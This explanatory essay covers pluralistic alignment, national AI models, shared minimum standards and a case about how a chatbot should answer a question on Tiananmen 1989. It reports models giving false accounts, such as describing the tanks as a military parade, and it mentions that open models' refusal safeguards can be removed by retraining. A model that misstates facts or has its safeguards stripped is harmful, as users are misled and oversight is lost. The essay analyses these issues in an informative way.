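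### Three kinds of pluralism in one model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a single model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
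- A steerable model adapts to a stated value, school of thought or group, and gives an answer that really follows from it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of that population would recommend a job abroad, so does the model in 30% of its replies.

If a user asked about the job abroad and the ageing parent, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the case for each choice in one reply. A steerable model would stress duty to family if the user had said this mattered most. Distributional pluralism suits simulations of public opinion better than advice, because each user asking for advice would get one answer at random.

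All three require someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which views a model may adopt, or which population it should match. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers creates false balance, that steering by broad group labels can produce stereotypes, and that matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion. Their definition also lets "top-down restrictions", such as safety rules, limit what counts as reasonable. A government could use them to exclude dissent, and a model that presented every remaining answer would still meet the definition.

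*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) adds that a model can offer many answers, adapt to its users and match a population while still dividing up the world in one fixed way. For example, all three kinds of model might treat the job abroad as the user's choice alone, although in some families parents and siblings would expect to share in the decision.

Serving many views doesn't require many models, although ordinary training makes a single model less pluralistic. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes it worse at adapting to different views and at matching how views are distributed in a population. A method called Spectrum Tuning, which uses more than 40 datasets, improved both abilities and also taught pretrained models to follow instructions. *Overton Pluralistic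 Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present a range of views.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. In an earlier system called Modular Pluralism, a general model queries smaller models that represent particular communities, and another model merges their answers. National models could replace the community models in such a system.

### Many views in the world, one view per user

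Suppose the world consists of countries A and B from the earlier example, with equal populations. In country A, 80% of people want to be advised to take the job, and in country B, 30% do. The table compares five ways of serving them.

| Arrangement | Advice to take the job | Users who get the advice they prefer | Users who see both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that follows the overall majority | 100% | 55% | None |
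| Two national models that each follow the local majority | 50% | 75% | None |
| One model that matches the combined population | 55% | 50.5% | None |
| One model that follows each user's stated view | 55% | 100% | None |
| One model that presents every reasonable answer | Both views every time | Everyone sees it beside the other view | All |

The national models do much better than a single model that follows the overall majority, but a quarter of users always get advice they don't want, and nobody sees both views. A researcher who pooled the models' answers might miss this and conclude that the world's models represent the world's opinions well, because the answers would split evenly, close to the 55% of people who favour the job.

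Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think this problem becomes much less serious when people can choose among many AI systems (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024). If everyone in the example could use either country's model, each person could get the advice they prefer. Like the earlier argument about coercion, this one holds only where governments allow foreign models and people switch between them.

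Nationality may also be the wrong basis for offering people a variety of models. Sorensen grouped annotators by the values that best explained their judgements, and these groups predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. The comparison doesn't establish how well nationality would predict judgements, but it suggests that two models built around different values could serve people better than two built around different populations.

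### Principles that people could accept for different reasons

Separate models would still need some common rules, and philosophers disagree about where those rules could come from. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles for people who will go on disagreeing, rather than for the true moral theory to build into machines. Even someone who had found that theory couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, a situation the philosopher John Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism".

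Rawls's solution for a single state was an "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same political principles for different reasons. One citizen might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and another because the state should stay out of religion. Rawls later extended the idea to relations between peoples, arguing that non-liberal societies could live by principles their own members endorse and still agree with liberal societies on rules for dealing with one another.

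This seems to favour national models, since each could follow the principles its own society endorses. Gabriel finds that appealing but gives three reasons why it isn't enough:

1. A society can widely support practices that are oppressive or dangerous to life, and whoever governs a territory doesn't thereby gain the right to decide how people use AI there.
2. Decent people from different societies still come into conflict, because each side follows its own moral common sense.
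3. AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide, like the internet, whose basic design has effects everywhere despite local controls.

The third reason has proved only partly right. Models built in China and India keep many Western defaults on everyday moral questions, as Gabriel's comparison with the internet would suggest. But Chinese models show that developers can make a model's political answers follow national rules while leaving the rest of its advice largely unchanged.

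#### Human rights as the common minimum

Gabriel's leading candidate for a global overlapping consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because they have seen that rights reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

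Deciding which rights to include is difficult. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but they cover little. They might stop a model from helping the police torture a prisoner, but they give no guidance on whether someone should move away from a parent. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give developers more direction, but they have much less support worldwide. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of a chatbot.

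Written principles for AI can hide the same disagreement. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 ethics documents, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded in 2020 that talk of a consensus might be premature. Governments still interpret the same words very differently. For example, China's safety rules and the American order on "woke" AI both require accurate answers, but the two governments differ on what counts as accurate.

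#### Fair procedures instead of agreed values

Gabriel later developed the argument with Geoff Keeling. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on their work, Gabriel (2025) rejects the idea that a model is aligned if it follows its user's intentions or is helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that these goals give too little guidance when a model's actions affect several people, and that they ignore the need to justify those actions to everyone affected. In his view, developers should align models to principles produced by a fair process. For the job abroad, this would mean giving some weight to the parent as well as the user.

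One possible process is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed their choice after reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. Negotiators who didn't know whether they would live in a rich country with its own model or a poor one that depends on imports might likewise choose different rules. Researchers would need to compare the veil's effects across countries to learn whether it leads people from different cultures to the same principles.

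### Living together without agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would converge on one ethics even with unlimited time and information. They point out that societies already function without such agreement. Opposing parties in a parliament pass laws together because they follow its procedures, and strangers share a road because they follow traffic rules. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking which values AI should have.

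Their alternative to alignment is "appropriateness", which depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support. A single model for every setting has to suit the least forgiving one, so it ends up sounding like a corporate helpline. They propose four design principles:

- Models should have more information about the setting in which they operate.
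- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the models they use.
- Models should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Several overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share the decisions.

These principles support local variation, but not national alignment as such. A country that let its religious groups, schools and companies adapt models in their own ways would fit them well. A ministry that set one list of values for every approved model would be the kind of central authority that the fourth principle is meant to prevent. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2024 paper that norms can do harm. If people consider it improper to discuss politics, those living under an unpopular authoritarian regime may never discover how many others dislike it. A chatbot that followed this norm would help keep the regime in power.

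Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism because, they argue, researchers can rigorously study methods for resolving conflict whatever norms each community holds. This is a good reply for disagreements about manners or fairness, but it is less convincing for disagreements about facts. They argue that standards of evidence are themselves norms that vary between cultures. On that view, a community that adapts a model's tone and advice has no clear reason not to adapt its account of an election or a massacre as well. They do distinguish disputes that better information could resolve from deeper conflicts of values, and a workable system of local models would have to rely heavily on that distinction.

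### When one model's faults spread

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models now support health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect every application that uses it. Of the notable models developed in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If three employers use models whose errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly reject about one qualified applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and judge the same information, all three will wrongly reject the same one in ten. Sorensen and colleagues cite research by Bommasani and colleagues that found this kind of uniformity increases unfairness.

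Uniformity may also damage the models. Their quality declines when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested whether a larger variety of models reduces this decline, comparing groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained one. It found that diversity did reduce the decline, but the experiment was far smaller than the real market and didn't test national values.

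Shared models can spread a government's restrictions as well as a company's mistakes. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study that found major models avoid criticising restrictive leaders. If they do, someone in a country with free speech could face limits that their own parliament never passed.

The evidence for these harms is fairly good, but national models wouldn't necessarily remove them. The safety report notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that when AI agents share underlying models or training data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For example, a Russian model built on Qwen provides little independent confirmation of Qwen's answers. To provide real protection, national models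 would need to be built from different underlying models and training data.

### What separate models might lose

There is already evidence that models from different countries give different accounts of the same facts. Chinese models repeat their government's version of political events more often than American ones do, and one Chinese model described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade. People who rely on different national models could plausibly come to believe different things, but this is still a forecast. Many people also get information from newspapers, relatives and foreign websites, and people in countries with controlled news were already getting a different account of events from the outside world long before chatbots.

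Safety standards have also begun to diverge. China's standard treats an answer that harms the national image as a risk, while the American government's tests of DeepSeek counted repeating the Chinese Communist Party's narratives as a fault. The same sentence about Taiwan could help a model pass under China's standard and count against it in the American tests. The evidence so far concerns political content. Governments might still compare results on whether a model helps people make weapons, because they all have reason to prevent that. If they stopped sharing those tests too, a buyer in a third country could find it hard to tell which model was safer.

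Countries already have different laws on moving data across borders. Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes how South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal information whose transfer to China had broken South Korean law. The organisation expects transfer rules to diverge further. These differences make it harder for a developer to use data from several countries at once, though they don't necessarily produce models with different values.

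The most speculative harm concerns agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf. Suppose a buyer's agent has learned to decline offers indirectly to avoid embarrassment, while a seller's agent treats anything short of an explicit refusal as interest. After days of messages, their owners could believe different things about the deal. Leibo and colleagues argue that when one person's AI deals with other people, the group's norms should decide what is appropriate. People in different countries may not belong to any such group. A shared convention, such as requiring every agent to mark an offer as accepted or refused, would solve this case without making the agents' values more alike. It would be harder to resolve a case in which one agent classifies a payment as a gift and the other classifies it as a bribe.

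Separate models could also weaken cooperation on the most serious risks. Leibo and colleagues describe a free-rider problem, in which one actor benefits from others' costly safety work without doing its share. Rival companies in the same country already have the same incentive, so national alignment would at most make an existing problem worse.

### Who sets the shared minimum?

Many of these harms would shrink if all models met a common minimum and varied only above it. Leibo and colleagues suggest a design like this, in which the provider of a base model would be responsible for its basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities would adapt copies of it. A developer could use the same base to build one comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country and another for a secular one.

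This gives the provider a great deal of power. Leibo and colleagues ask whether a provider may stop an extremist social network from adapting a model to deny the Holocaust, and answer only that it depends on the circumstances and the law. They also believe that supposedly neutral principles carry a particular culture's assumptions. If so, the provider's safeguards would carry them too.

OpenAI already sets such a minimum for its own models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes human safety and human rights as "paramount" to the company's mission. Yet OpenAI doesn't want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would mean judging morality at a very broad level. A company can't entirely avoid that role, since it has to decide what human rights require before a model can respect them.

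Governments could instead set the minimum by treaty, which would have more public authority, but the governments most likely to break the rules would help write them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* calls for limits that come from public procedures, respect rights and remain open to challenge. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI systems to unelected public health officials. People can accept these officials' decisions because elected bodies oversee their institutions and because the officials can give reasons that others can contest. A minimum for AI could meet both conditions within a democracy. No world parliament exists to oversee an international minimum, although courts and regulators in several countries could at least demand reasons.

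Whoever sets the minimum may not be able to enforce it on open models. Independent groups have retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer political questions that it used to refuse. A government could use the same technique to remove a safeguard it disliked.

### When a national rule contradicts the minimum

In the case of the job abroad, a model in one country can stress family duty and a model in another can stress ambition without breaking any plausible minimum. A conflict arises when a national rule requires something that the minimum forbids.

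A student in China might ask a chatbot what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when troops killed protesters. Under the shared minimum, models may not give false accounts of events. China's safety standard doesn't mention 1989, but a company would have good reason to worry that a full answer harms the national image or social stability. The company has four main options.

| What the model does | National rule | Shared minimum | What the student learns |
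|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the killings | Probably broken | Kept | What happened |
| Declines without a reason | Kept | Kept on a narrow reading | That the model won't discuss it |
| Presents the tanks as a parade | Kept | Broken | Something false |
| Leaves out the killings and says that the law required an omission | Uncertain | Kept | That something is missing, and why |

Appealing to human rights doesn't settle which option is right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, but it lets states restrict it by law when necessary for national security or public order. The Chinese government could invoke that exception. Most human rights lawyers would reply that hiding a massacre isn't necessary for either purpose, but both sides would be arguing from the same treaty.

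The fourth option follows the policy in OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*. Local versions may change a model's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If a law requires the company to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. The company must also mark anything it adds.

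This is a sensible compromise because governments would find it easier to accept disclosure of an omission than the omitted facts themselves. The student would at least know there was something to look up. But many students won't look, so the government still gets much of what it wants. The policy also seems inconsistent, because leaving out the deaths changes the balance of the facts even when the model discloses the omission.

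A government determined to hide the event could also ban the notice. The company would then have to break the law, mislead the student or leave the market. If it left, it would keep to its minimum, but the student would have only the remaining models, including any that describe a military parade.
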